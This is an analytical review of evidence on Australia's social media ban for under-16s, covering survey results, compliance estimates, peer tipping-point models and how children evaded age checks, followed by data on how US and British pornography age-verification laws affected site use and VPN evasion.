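Several things could explain the difference. Many of the removed accounts were probably dormant, and some children had more than one on the same platform. A child who opens a new account after losing the old one can be counted twice. Platforms may also have closed some adults' accounts by mistake, and Meta has not published an error rate or the number of people affected. Some children may have hidden accounts from the survey. The number of removed accounts therefore measures how much work the companies did, but it is a poor guide to how many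 children left. After Meta's announcement, Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, said that "far too many kids" were still on social media, according to Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*.

### What children told eSafety

eSafety designed its evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, with one parent each. In March and April 2026 it went back to only 1,021 of these pairs, partly to avoid tiring out families that it plans to follow for two years. Its analysis covers the 803 children who were still under 16.

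The same children answered both surveys, so a change in who took part cannot explain the results. But the analysis has no comparison group. The second survey included 218 people aged 16 or 17, whom eSafety left out of the analysis because the law does not cover them. For that same reason, their answers could have shown how social media use was changing without the ban.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
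|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Had a Facebook account | 12.4% | 11.2% |

All of these changes except those for Instagram and Facebook were statistically significant. eSafety uses a strict test, reporting a change only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

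The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share using the platforms fell by only about 4. Of every 100 children, 37 had an account both before and after the law, 13 had one only before, and 5 had one only after. Of the 13 who no longer had an account, 10 still used a restricted platform without one and 3 had stopped altogether. Those 3 were about 6% of the children who had an account before the law.

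Much of the remaining use is probably YouTube, which 73.6% of children still used after the law. Since they can legally watch it without an account, the 42.1% with accounts is a better measure of non-compliance than the 81.5% figure.

Children also reported using social media about as often as before, with around three in five using it at least daily in both surveys. In the second survey, they reported spending an average of just over two hours on it on a school day and almost four on a weekend day. eSafety did not ask about hours in the first survey, so the surveys don't show whether time spent had fallen.

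Parents became less aware of their children's social media use. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Among 10- to 12-year-olds, it rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had worked.

Surveys of parents are a poor guide to the law's success because parents cannot report accounts they do not know about. In an eSafety survey of 898 parents in January and February 2026, the share who said their child had an account fell from just under half before the law to 31.3%, according to AEI's *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working*. Children surveyed a few weeks later reported a much smaller fall. The parents' children were slightly younger, aged 8 to 15, which may explain part of the difference.

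### Why children still had accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts why that was, and they could give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* singles this out as the number to remember from the survey. It needs some care, because it appears to count any child who gave this reason for at least one platform. On individual platforms the share ranged from 28.2% of account holders on Facebook to 48.7% on YouTube, so most children with a TikTok or Snapchat account gave some other reason or none.

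The next most common reason, at 37.1%, was that the account listed the child's age as 16 or over. This is circumvention by the child, though some children may have entered a false birth year long before the law to get past the old minimum age of 13. It can also be non-compliance by the platform, since eSafety had told companies not to rely on self-declared ages.

Another 18.2% said that an age check had wrongly passed them. One parent reported that a face scan had judged both of her children, aged 13 and 15, to be over 16. Others had used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID (12%), had help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing one (8.5%) or used a VPN (7.4%).

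Children have no reason to hide their location with a VPN if no platform has asked them to prove their age. The survey's low VPN figure therefore reflects how little effort they needed to keep their accounts under weak enforcement. It doesn't show how many would use a VPN if the checks were strict.

### Over-16s as a comparison group

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) included teenagers too old for the ban in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the medical journal BMJ. They recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law began and surveyed 408 of them again about three months afterwards. The table groups them by age at the second survey.

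| Age | Used social media every day, before | After | Average time score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-13 | 51% | 49% | 2.64 | 2.49 |
| 14-15 | 78% | 69% | 3.40 | 3.13 |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% | 3.76 | 3.84 |

The time score runs from 0 to 6, where 3 means two hours a day and 4 means three hours.

Daily use fell by about 9 points among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose by about as much among over-16s over the same months. If the younger group would have followed the same path without the law, the law cut their daily use by an estimated 17 points, almost twice the observed fall, based on a difference-in-differences calculation from the underlying counts.

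That is probably too generous. Barnes and colleagues also asked about daily use of the restricted platforms specifically. It fell from 77% to 65% among 14- and 15-year-olds and from 89% to 85% among the over-16s in the comparison group, which gives an effect of about 8 points. The comparison group's answers to two very similar questions moved in opposite directions, which suggests that much of the movement was noise. The group had only about 100 people, so a handful of changed answers could shift the result by several points.

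The over-16s are not a perfect comparison. In most of Australia, teenagers can start learning to drive at 16, and many change or leave school, so their habits might be changing for other reasons. The law may also have affected them, since a fifth of those using restricted platforms said a platform had asked for a selfie or picture to check their age.

Barnes and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design for their main analysis, and did not use difference-in-differences. A regression discontinuity design compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months is much like one aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the law covers only the younger one. If social media use jumps at 16, the law is a likely cause.

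The estimates showed no clear jump in use at age 16. The estimated difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The largest possible difference is 100 points, so this result rules out almost nothing. The estimate for time spent was also too imprecise to show whether use had changed.

The study was too small for its method, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it was underpowered. The method could use only teenagers close to their 16th birthday, which left 87 people for the daily-use estimate. Even the original plan, for 450 recruits, was designed to detect only gaps of at least 45 percentage points, such as a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. News that it found no effect on social media use is easy to overinterpret, because the study would probably have missed a fall of 10 or 20 points at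 the age limit.

Among under-16s who answered the second survey, more than 90% in both age groups had used a restricted platform in the previous week. Barnes and colleagues report lower shares, 86% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 89% of 14- and 15-year-olds, down from 95% and 98% in the first survey. They divided by everyone originally recruited, including those who had dropped out, so most of the apparent fall comes from missing answers.

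Most of these users still had their own accounts (54% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 68% of 14- and 15-year-olds). Using someone else's account was more common in the younger group (29%, compared with 9% of the older group), while fake accounts were slightly more common in the older group. Only 2% to 3% used a VPN or similar tool. The most common age check was asking users their age, which eSafety had told platforms not to rely on.

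The sample has weaknesses that a larger size would not fix. Two-thirds of the participants lived in New South Wales, and the team recruited some families through social media advertisements. Most answers are self-reported, though some participants' screenshots of their phone usage showed a similar pattern.

### Messaging, games and AI chatbots

A common objection to the ban is that children would move to other services. The clearest sign of this is that the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% in eSafety's survey. Daily online gaming rose slightly, from 26.4% to 29.0%. Pinterest, which eSafety did not list as restricted, grew from 16.6% to 21.8%, but Reddit, which is on the list, also grew, from 6.1% to 9.4%.

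The ban may not have caused these changes. The first survey ran from the end of the Australian school year into the summer holidays, and the second took place during the school year. Children also reported doing more homework in the second survey, and eSafety suggests that the timing of the surveys explains the increase. Messaging could have risen for the same reason, as classmates made plans and discussed assignments.

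Differences between boys and girls also count against the idea that children simply replaced social media with messaging. Girls messaged more often after the law but used social media as often as before. Boys used social media less, but their messaging did not rise significantly. Replacement should have produced both changes in the same group.

eSafety found no significant difference in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. The number who had used one in the past four weeks rose from 442 to 462 of the 803 children, or from about 55% to 58%.

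This does not rule out a shift towards AI companions in particular, because eSafety asked about all these products in a single question that gave ChatGPT and Character.AI as examples. In its separate survey of AI use, only 4% of children had used a companion service in the past four weeks, which would be about 32 children in a sample of 803. If the ban had driven another 16 to companions, the number of companion users would have risen by half, but the combined figure would have risen by at most 2 percentage points.

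Barnes and colleagues asked about AI companions separately, and the answers suggested that the law had not shifted participants' time toward them. Depending on the age group, 23% to 40% of participants said they had spent less time with AI companions since the law began, and 8% to 12% said more. These numbers are hard to take literally, since only about 8% of Australian children have ever used a companion service. Many participants were probably thinking of general-purpose chatbots, and some may have chosen "less" because they had never used a companion.

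There is no sign that the ban pushed children towards AI in its first three months. But children who keep their social media accounts have little need for a replacement. If enforcement improved and many more lost their accounts, more could turn to AI.

### Why the survey could not detect a change in wellbeing

The law's purpose is to protect children's health and development, but eSafety found no significant change in their sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress. Most children (65.4%) said the law had made no difference to them, compared with 29% who had expected this before it began. Another 19.9% reported a negative effect, compared with 43.8% who had expected one, and 11.5% reported a positive effect, compared with 19.3%.

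The average distress score, where higher is worse, fell from 11.4 to 10.0. eSafety describes distress as unchanged, although a fall of that size is large for a sample of nearly 800. Even if the fall is real, the law is an unlikely cause, because average wellbeing fell slightly over the same months, from 18.4 to 18.0, and most children were using social media as often as before. The first survey also came just before a ban that many children dreaded, which may have raised their distress.

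We can learn little from a result of "no change" here because the share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If giving up an account improves wellbeing by 0.2 SD and the other 90% of children gain nothing, the average improvement is only 0.02 SD.

The next step is to work out the smallest average change that 803 children could reveal. Because each child answered twice, the survey is more precise than a comparison of two separate groups. How much more depends on how closely a child's two answers match. With a correlation of 0.6 between them, which is an assumption, and a simple random sample, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) would be:

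√(2 × (1 − 0.6) ÷ 803) ≈ 0.032 SD

A real change must be about 3.4 times the standard error, or 0.11 SD, to have an 80% chance of passing eSafety's 1% significance test. That is more than five times the expected effect. The estimate is consistent with eSafety's results, in which the smallest change in an average score that passed the test was 0.09 SD.

For the survey to reliably detect a benefit, the children who gave up their accounts would have had to improve by about 1.1 standard deviations (SD). That would move a child from the middle of the group to ahead of about 86% of it, which is far more than one would expect from closing a TikTok account. Detecting an average change of 0.02 SD would take around 23,000 children. The survey also could not have reliably detected a similarly small loss of wellbeing among children who missed their friends online.

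These figures are also optimistic, because most children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms. If only the 3% who stopped altogether benefited, the average effect would be 0.006 SD.

Larger surveys will be of limited help. If the full group answered again and included about 3,200 under-16s, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.05 SD. A benefit of 0.2 SD among children who gave up their accounts would then be detectable only if the law led about a quarter of all children to do so. Stronger enforcement would therefore help more than a larger sample to show whether the policy works. Without a comparison group, a real benefit would still be hard to distinguish from a seasonal change.

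### Younger children and later results

The law may work better for children who have not yet joined social media. The Star's *Australia’s social media ban is floundering. Can it still help younger kids?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a 12-year-old who got a smartphone the month the law took effect and has been asking his mother for TikTok since. Some parents hope the ban will help them keep refusing. Barnes and colleagues also think that the greatest benefits may come from delaying children's first use, and that the full effects may not be clear for a decade.

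eSafety's survey gives some support to this idea. The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds felt less pressure to allow what other parents allow, and argued less with their children about using social media. But some of that peace may come from ignorance, since this was also the group whose parents became less aware of their children's use. The share of 10- to 12-year-olds who used a restricted platform did not fall significantly.

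Little has come out since the three-month surveys. In June, AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile, which found that 78% of under-16s still used social media. Only 31% had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16, so face scans had turned away about one child in six.

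eSafety planned its six-month survey for June and July 2026, but does not appear to have published the results by early December. Barnes and colleagues planned their next survey for that month. eSafety's last survey, due in late 2027, may provide a better test of the effect on younger children. Those who were 10 when the study began will be about 12 by then, and eSafety can compare them with the 12-year-olds it surveyed just before the ban.

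## Why most Australian teenagers stayed on social media

Most under-16s may have stayed on social media because their friends did, or because platforms barely enforced the law. Stricter checks could still work if weak enforcement was the main reason. If friends were the main reason and the law removes only a few teenagers, it will be hard to keep even those few away.

The main evidence about friends comes from surveys in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that about 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the law four months after it began, and about 5% after six months.

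### How the team measured adherence

*Why Bans Fail*, the first version of the paper by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), used two surveys of Australian teenagers. In March and early April 2026, the team asked 507 people aged 14 to 18, including 228 under 16, about their social media use. Later in April, it asked another 328, aged 13 to 18, how their decisions depended on their peers. A follow-up in June reached 792 teenagers, 423 of whom had also taken part in April, according to *Social media*, an account from the Max Planck Society, the research organisation where co-author Christopher Roth works.

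In the first survey, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds. The team assumed that without the law the younger group would have used the platforms as much as the older one. Since 63.8 is about 73% of 87.1, it concluded that about 27% of the younger teenagers who would otherwise have used the platforms were adhering to the age limit. The share of under-16s who were off the platforms was higher, at 36%, because some would not have used them anyway.

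The adherence estimate depends on the comparison group. Use rose with age, from 81% at 16 to 91% at 18, so 14-year-olds would probably have used the platforms less than 18-year-olds even without a law. Adherence would be about 21% if the comparison group were 16-year-olds alone, and 35% if it were American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom used the platforms. Sampling error is roughly 8 percentage points in either direction.

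Teenagers might also lie about breaking a rule. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked them to roll a die in private, answer "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6, and tell the truth on any other number. Nobody could tell whether any one "yes" was true, but the team could subtract the expected number of forced answers from the total. This gave an estimate of 64.5%, almost the same as from asking directly. The team warns that people often misunderstand this method.

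### The tipping-point argument

Social media is worth less to a teenager whose friends have left. Each teenager therefore has a threshold, the share of peers who would have to leave before he or she would leave too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described collective behaviour this way in 1978. Take a school year of 100 teenagers with these invented thresholds:

| Number who must be off social media | Teenagers with this threshold | Total willing to stay off |
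|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 80 | 50 | 85 |
| 100 | 15 | 100 |

Suppose a new law gets 27 of the teenagers off social media. Only 20 are willing to stay off when 27 are off, so 7 go back. With 20 off, the ten who need at least 25 to be off go back too. The remaining 10 are all willing to stay off, so the number stops there. If the law instead got 80 off at once, 85 would be willing to stay off, and the number would rise to 85 and stay there. The tipping point is 80, and any number between 10 and 80 falls back to 10.

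In the April survey, under-16s said on average that 68% of their peers would have to leave social media before they would. They estimated that 30% had left, close to the team's figure of 27%. Bursztyn and colleagues concluded that adherence was more likely to fall than to rise and would settle at about 15%.

Even with an average threshold of two-thirds, adherence would not necessarily sustain itself once two-thirds had left. In the example, the average is about 66 but the tipping point is 80. The real answers were less favourable. Half of the teenagers gave a threshold of 80% or more, and at almost every level of adherence, the share willing to stay off was smaller than the share already off. Taken literally, these answers mean that there was no tipping point, and that high adherence would last only as long as something other than friends kept it up.

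Sunstein is more optimistic. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here?* that if about three-quarters of teenagers were off social media, the rest would probably follow, though he concedes that self-reported thresholds are weaker evidence than actual behaviour. The thresholds also come from only 129 under-16s answering a hypothetical question.

The teenagers who had left in April don't fit the model well either. On average, they thought 45% of their peers had stopped, but said they would stop only if 60% did. By their own account, then, many had no reason to be off social media. Some were probably off because the platforms had removed their accounts.

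#### What changed between versions

The estimate for the four-month survey barely changed between versions, but the level at which adherence was expected to settle did. It was 15% in the April paper and 18% in a May summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, *Why Bans Fail* (2026). Bursztyn and colleagues' June policy brief, also titled *Why Bans Fail* (2026), drew on about 2,000 teenagers and put it in the low single digits. The early versions gave the average threshold as about three-quarters in some passages and two-thirds in others, while the later ones used two-thirds. The share of under-16s who expected personal consequences for breaking the rule fell from 22% to about one in ten.

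These changes matter for judging the April prediction, which correctly anticipated a drop in adherence but not the later level of about 5%.

#### The fall in June

The June survey is the best evidence for the argument. The Max Planck Society reports that half of the teenagers said they had left at least one restricted platform and then returned, and 63% said more of their friends were using social media than a month earlier. Past-week use among 14- and 15-year-olds had risen from 64% to 92%. Adherence also fell sharply among the 93 under-16s who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part cannot fully explain the overall drop.

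But use seems to have risen among older teenagers too. If 92% use means 6% adherence, as the Max Planck Society reports, use in the comparison group must have risen from about 87% in April to about 98%, unless the team changed its method. The law did not cover these teenagers at either time, so the increase must have another cause, such as the season or a difference in how people answered. The same cause may account for part of the 28-point rise among under-16s.

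### Friends and popularity

Teenagers were much more likely to use social media if they thought their friends did. Of under-16s who thought that all five of their closest friends still used a restricted platform, 86% used one themselves, compared with 15% of those who thought none did. This does not prove that friends cause each other to stay, because teenagers choose friends like themselves and may assume that others behave as they do. Of the teenagers still using the platforms, 42% gave staying in touch with friends as a reason and 27% mentioned fear of missing out. About half gave neither reason, so friends are only part of the explanation.

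In the updated survey, 45% of teenagers also said that those who obey the law are less popular than those who don't, while 4% said they are more popular and 51% saw no difference. Under-16s still using the platforms averaged 366 Instagram followers, against 201 for those who had stopped. Follower counts are a poor measure of popularity here, since people who keep posting tend to gain followers. But if popular teenagers do stay, the departure of less popular ones does little to persuade the rest to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues contrast this with smoking, where groups of connected people quit together and the remaining smokers moved to the edge of their social circles.

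It is less clear that leaving makes teenagers lonely. In the April survey, those who had left found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored, but also felt less pressure to check their phones. In *Australia's social media ban* (2026), a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, 43% of children who had lost all their accounts said this had a positive effect on how connected they felt to friends and family, and 31% said the effect was negative.

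### How children kept their access

*From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how little effort it took to stay on social media. The study is based on five focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16, held between December 2025 and February 2026. Its title compares the children to the "phone phreaks" of the 1960s, who manipulated telephone networks to make free calls.

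The children described three kinds of workaround. The simplest was giving false information, such as an invented birth date or an older relative's identity document. Some switched devices or opened new accounts, and one girl had made a spare account before the ban in case she lost her first. Others got past face scans by wearing a disguise or having someone older do the scan. They learned these methods from friends, at school and on social media. Several had lied about their age years earlier to get past the platforms' minimum age of 13.

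Many of the children had not needed a workaround to stay on social media. One boy was warned that his account might close within three days, but it stayed open. A girl who lost her Snapchat account was let back in about a week later. The children talked about VPNs but had found easier ways around the restrictions. None had moved to another platform, and one girl said "there's no kind of alternate version of TikTok". However, AdNews reported that Pureprofile's June survey found moves to YouTube Kids and Discord.

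Of the two girls who held back, one did not know whether her parents would allow a face scan, and the other thought the rules existed for a reason. A boy argued that parents have more power than the government because they can delete the app. The interviews help explain the survey figures, but they included only fifteen middle-class city children, so they can't show how common such responses are. The children were also interviewed in a group, and some may have exaggerated or kept quiet in front of their peers.

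The Molly Rose Foundation surveyed 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 in March 2026. Of those who still had accounts, 70% said it had been easy to get around the ban. The table compares the survey's results with those of Barnes and colleagues' BMJ study and the first survey by Bursztyn and colleagues. Some of the BMJ study's results are taken from Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

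| How children kept access | Molly Rose Foundation, children with accounts on the four main platforms | Barnes and colleagues, adolescents surveyed | Bursztyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform took no action against an old account | 60–64% | – | – |
| Got past an age check on an old account | 22–25% | – | 57% (lied when asked to verify age) |
| New or fake account with a false age | 10–14% | 15–19% | 44% (false birth date at sign-up) |
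| Another person's account or help | 7–10% | 9–29% | 42% |
| Private browsing | – | Up to 11% | – |
| VPN | 4–5% | 2–3% | 30% |

The figures in the last column are much higher, probably because they measure awareness rather than use. The question in the paper's appendix asks which methods teenagers know about, so the 30% for VPNs is best understood as the share who had heard of people using one.

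### The case that enforcement was too weak to test the theory

If most platforms took no action, the surveys may reveal little about how friends affect teenagers' compliance with a properly enforced law. In the first survey, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed. eMarketer's *70% of Australian minors still use social media* reports that after the first wave of removals, platforms acted against only another 310,000 accounts by March. eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible non-compliance. Sunstein himself told the Harvard Gazette that enforcement looked "soft".

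Thresholds make enforcement more important. In an opinion piece, Bursztyn and Sunstein set out the natural argument for a ban: it is hard for one teenager to leave alone, but a law can get everyone to leave at once. Australia's law never got everyone to leave. In the invented school year, suppose platforms permanently lock out 50 of the 100 teenagers, chosen at random. About 18 of the others would then leave by choice, and the total would stop at 68. If platforms locked out 75, about 9 of the remaining 25 would leave, taking the total past 80, and another 12 or so would follow. Weak enforcement could therefore fail in a population where strict enforcement would work.

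The government defended the law in July by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison has limits because, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, shops can check age when they sell alcohol, whereas a teenager can open a social media app on any device at any time.

Peer norms had also begun to shift. The team said the social environment had "barely moved", but its surveys began after the law took effect, so they could not measure a change from before. eSafety's surveys could, and they found that the share of children who thought most people their age used social media had fallen from 85% to 74%, though this is still far from the two-thirds who would have to leave.

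The team's suggested remedies include rewards for staying off, publicity campaigns, time limits and a cut-off by school year, so that 15-year-olds would not share classrooms with 16-year-olds who can use social media freely. A girl in the focus groups proposed a similar cut-off. The team also reports that 72% of under-16s would rather have an app that limits their use than a ban. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, Duckworth advises it, and both own shares in it. The company had no role in the research, and the preference is unsurprising, but other teams should test whether such apps work.

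### Why estimates of adherence differ

In surveys from the first half of 2026, the share of under-16s still on social media ranged from about 20% to more than 90%, mostly because the surveys counted different things.

| Source | Ages | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry data | 13–15 | February | Just over 20% used TikTok, and about as many used Snapchat |
| eSafety | 10–15 | March–April | 42% had their own account on a restricted platform |
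| Molly Rose Foundation | 12–15 | March | 54% had access to an active account |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | March–April | 64% had used a restricted platform in the past week |
| eSafety | 10–15 | March–April | 82% had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks |
| Barnes and colleagues | 12–15 | About March | More than 85% had used a restricted platform in the past week |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | June | 92% had used a restricted platform in the past week |

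The lowest figures, from Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026), cover one app at a time, so a teenager who leaves TikTok but still watches YouTube counts as having left in the TikTok figure. Figures based on accounts miss children who watch without logging in, which the law allows.

Surveys also base their percentages on different groups. The Molly Rose Foundation's headline figure of 61% is the share of children with accounts before the law who still had one. eMarketer's 70% comes from an eSafety result that Nansen and colleagues describe as parents' reports about children who already had accounts, so it does not show that 70% of all minors still used social media.

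Bursztyn and colleagues found 64% in the same months that Barnes and colleagues found more than 85%, and differences in what the surveys count do not explain the gap. Both asked about the past week and covered similar ages, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the Molly Rose Foundation's survey as independent support for their estimate, but both recruited through the same youth panel, YouthInsight, and the two figures measure different things. Online surveys are also unlikely to reach children who have gone offline, as Gizmodo's *Majority of Australian Teens Say Social Media Ban Not Working* notes, which would make the surveys overstate use.

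Applying the team's method to eSafety's data, with the children's own earlier answers as the comparison, gives an adherence of about 5%, the same as the team's figure for June. Use fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. About 26% of the children who had accounts before the law no longer had one, which is close to the 25% the team found in April. The best estimate is therefore that around a quarter of young account holders lost or gave up their accounts, but only about one in twenty users stopped using the platforms. The team's April figure is probably too high as a measure of use, and the fall to 5% probably overstates how many teenagers returned.

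The choice of adherence figure matters because any average benefit of the law would be five times as large at 25% adherence as at 5%.

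## Age checks and gaming curfews in records of actual use

The estimates of how many Australian teenagers obeyed the age limit all depend on what teenagers told researchers. Metering software on a phone or computer avoids that problem by recording each website visit, even one the user has forgotten or wouldn't admit to. It also records how many minutes each visit lasted, which few people can report accurately.

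Logs also have limits. They cover only people who agree to tracking, some of whom will behave differently because of it. Many logs miss private browsing, a browser mode that saves no history, which matters particularly for pornography. In the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, 52% of people who watch pornography online said they always use private browsing for it. A log may also record that a page opened but not whether the visitor saw a video or a request for ID. The largest set of logs on age checks, from the United States, includes no minors' devices.

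### What happened when Pornhub closed

Brown and colleagues used logs from Comscore, which measures internet audiences. Comscore recruits Americans through online ads and typically gives them free software for installing its meter. The data cover about 550,000 devices between January 2022 and December 2024. Comscore records each device under its owner's home location, so if someone in Texas visits Pornhub using a VPN to appear to be in California, Comscore still counts the visit as coming from Texas.

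The study tracked devices from 16 weeks before Pornhub blocked a state's visitors to eight weeks after, and compared them with devices in states where the site was still open. In the second month after the block, time on Pornhub was 54% lower than predicted from the comparison states. Time on XVideos rose by about a third, and time on XNXX by a fifth.

Total time on the more than 200,000 adult sites in the logs fell by 8%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 11%. It fell by only 3% in the first month, so eight weeks may be too short to show the long-term effect.

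The 25 most popular adult sites accounted for about three-quarters of the total time. To find out where the time went, the team classified each of these sites as complying or not.

| What happened to every 100 hours spent on the top 25 sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the laws | About 50 |
| Continued on complying sites, which the team attributes to VPNs | About 30 |
| Moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the laws | About 10 |
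| No longer spent on adult sites | About 10 |

Brown and colleagues found no sign that the lost hours went to smaller adult sites. Some may have gone to TikTok and Reddit, where users can also find adult material, but the estimated increases there were imprecise and far too small to account for the loss.

The 30 hours are the least certain figure in the table, because Comscore does not record whether a VPN is running. The team counted all remaining time on complying sites as evasion. That is reasonable for Pornhub, which blocked everyone in nearly all of these states. But subtracting Pornhub's minutes from the total shows that more than half of the remaining time was on other complying sites, which lost only about a fifth of their use. Some of those sites let adults in after an age check, so part of the time spent there may have been legal.

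The team also classified some sites by whether they restricted access in May 2026, well over a year after the browsing data end. If a site began to comply only in 2025, its ordinary visitors in 2024 would be miscounted as VPN users. The true VPN figure could therefore be lower than 30 hours, and the true figure for sites that ignored the laws could be higher than 50. This classification doesn't affect the 10 hours that ended.

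### Evasion and switching as a formula

The same numbers give a general formula for what an access restriction achieves:

reduction = share of use on complying services × (1 − share evading − share switching)

The last two shares refer to the time that people used to spend on complying services. In the American data, about half of all time was on complying sites. Users kept up about 60% of that half by evading the block, and they moved about 20% of it to other sites:

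0.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10

A regulator who looked only at Pornhub's traffic would have seen a fall more than five times as large as the real one.

Policymakers can try to change any of the three terms, but blocking one workaround sends some people to another. Aylo, Pornhub's owner, wants phones and computers to verify their owner's age once and pass the result to every adult site, which would make a VPN useless. People who now use VPNs could still switch to sites that ignore the law. The table shows some possible outcomes, based on invented assumptions about what people would do instead.

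| Case | Calculation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The American laws as they worked | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 − 0.2) | 10% |
| VPNs stop working, and half of the time they kept up moves to other sites while half ends | 0.5 × (1 − 0 − 0.5) | 25% |
| Every site complies, and those who would have switched use VPNs | 1 × (1 − 0.8 − 0) | 20% |
| Every site complies, and those who would have switched stop | 1 × (1 − 0.6 − 0) | 40% |

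Even if every site complied, most use would continue as long as VPNs remained as popular as they were in the American data.

The formula measures total hours, and a few heavy users account for nearly all of them. Two-thirds of the devices had no visits to adult sites. Among those that did, the heaviest third accounted for about 95% of the time. A law that kept every curious 12-year-old off Pornhub but stopped no heavy users would hardly change the total, although many supporters would call it a success.

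### Young adults as a stand-in for teenagers

Everyone in the Comscore panel is an adult, but the laws are meant to protect children. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence on minors and found two conflicting clues.

Time on adult sites fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds, the adults closest in age to teenagers, than among 25- to 44-year-olds, apparently because the younger group used VPNs more. If 16-year-olds behave like 20-year-olds, the laws reduced their time on these sites by less than the 8% measured for all adults.

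The other clue is that time on adult sites fell more on home computers in households with children than in those without. Children sometimes share these computers with their parents, so the larger drop could mean that children gave up more readily than adults, perhaps because they knew fewer alternatives. It could also mean that parents gave up more readily than other adults.

Neither gap is strong evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between age groups about one time in 22, and one as large as the gap between households about one time in 38. The team compared many subgroups, so one or two such gaps could easily be accidental. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive. Total time fell by 15% or less in every group they examined, including young adults.

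American teenagers can also watch pornography on social media, which the laws exempt. In a 2023 survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44% of teenagers who deliberately watched pornography did so weekly on pornography sites and 38% did so weekly on social media.

### What search data can and cannot show

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied the same laws in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, using Google's published figures on how popular a search term is in each state. For each state with a law, they combined states without one into a "synthetic control", a weighted mix whose searches before the law closely matched that state's. They then compared searches in the two after the law.

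The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than in the synthetic control. Searches for its largest rival, which ignored the laws, were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The team repeated the analysis with many different methods and control states, producing 3,200 estimates that were consistent with what they had predicted in advance.

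These percentages don't show that nearly everybody who left the complying site went to its rival. Google's figures are relative, so a percentage change in one term can't be compared directly with a percentage change in another. Suppose people in a state search for the complying site 1,000 times a day and for its rival 400 times. A fall of 51% removes 510 searches, and a rise of 48.1% adds only 192. If the rival had started with 1,100 searches, the same rise would have added 529, more than the complying site lost.

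Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. Someone can look up a VPN once and use it for years, or type a site's address without searching. Google assigns searches to states by internet address, so the Texas figures miss searches by people in Texas whose VPN runs through California. Part of the fall in searches could therefore come from people who now reach the same site through a VPN.

Lang and colleagues checked their measure against estimates of website traffic and found that searches and visits rose and fell together. The search data and the Comscore data show the same direction of change, and the fall in searches for the complying site is close to the 54% fall in time on Pornhub. But only the Comscore data could show that most of the use continued.

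Georgia Tech researchers judged adult sites' overall compliance with age-check laws to be low. In a web survey, they found age-check software on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, which require it. They also found it on more than 500 sites in New York, which has no such law, so some companies evidently apply one state's rule elsewhere.

### Britain after July 2025

Since 25 July 2025, Britain has required sites that host users' pornographic videos, such as Pornhub, to check ages by an effective method such as a face scan or photo ID. Ofcom reports that the ten most popular pornography sites all do so now. XVideos and XNXX are among the sites that check ages. By June 2026, 64 of the top 100 pornography sites had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors.

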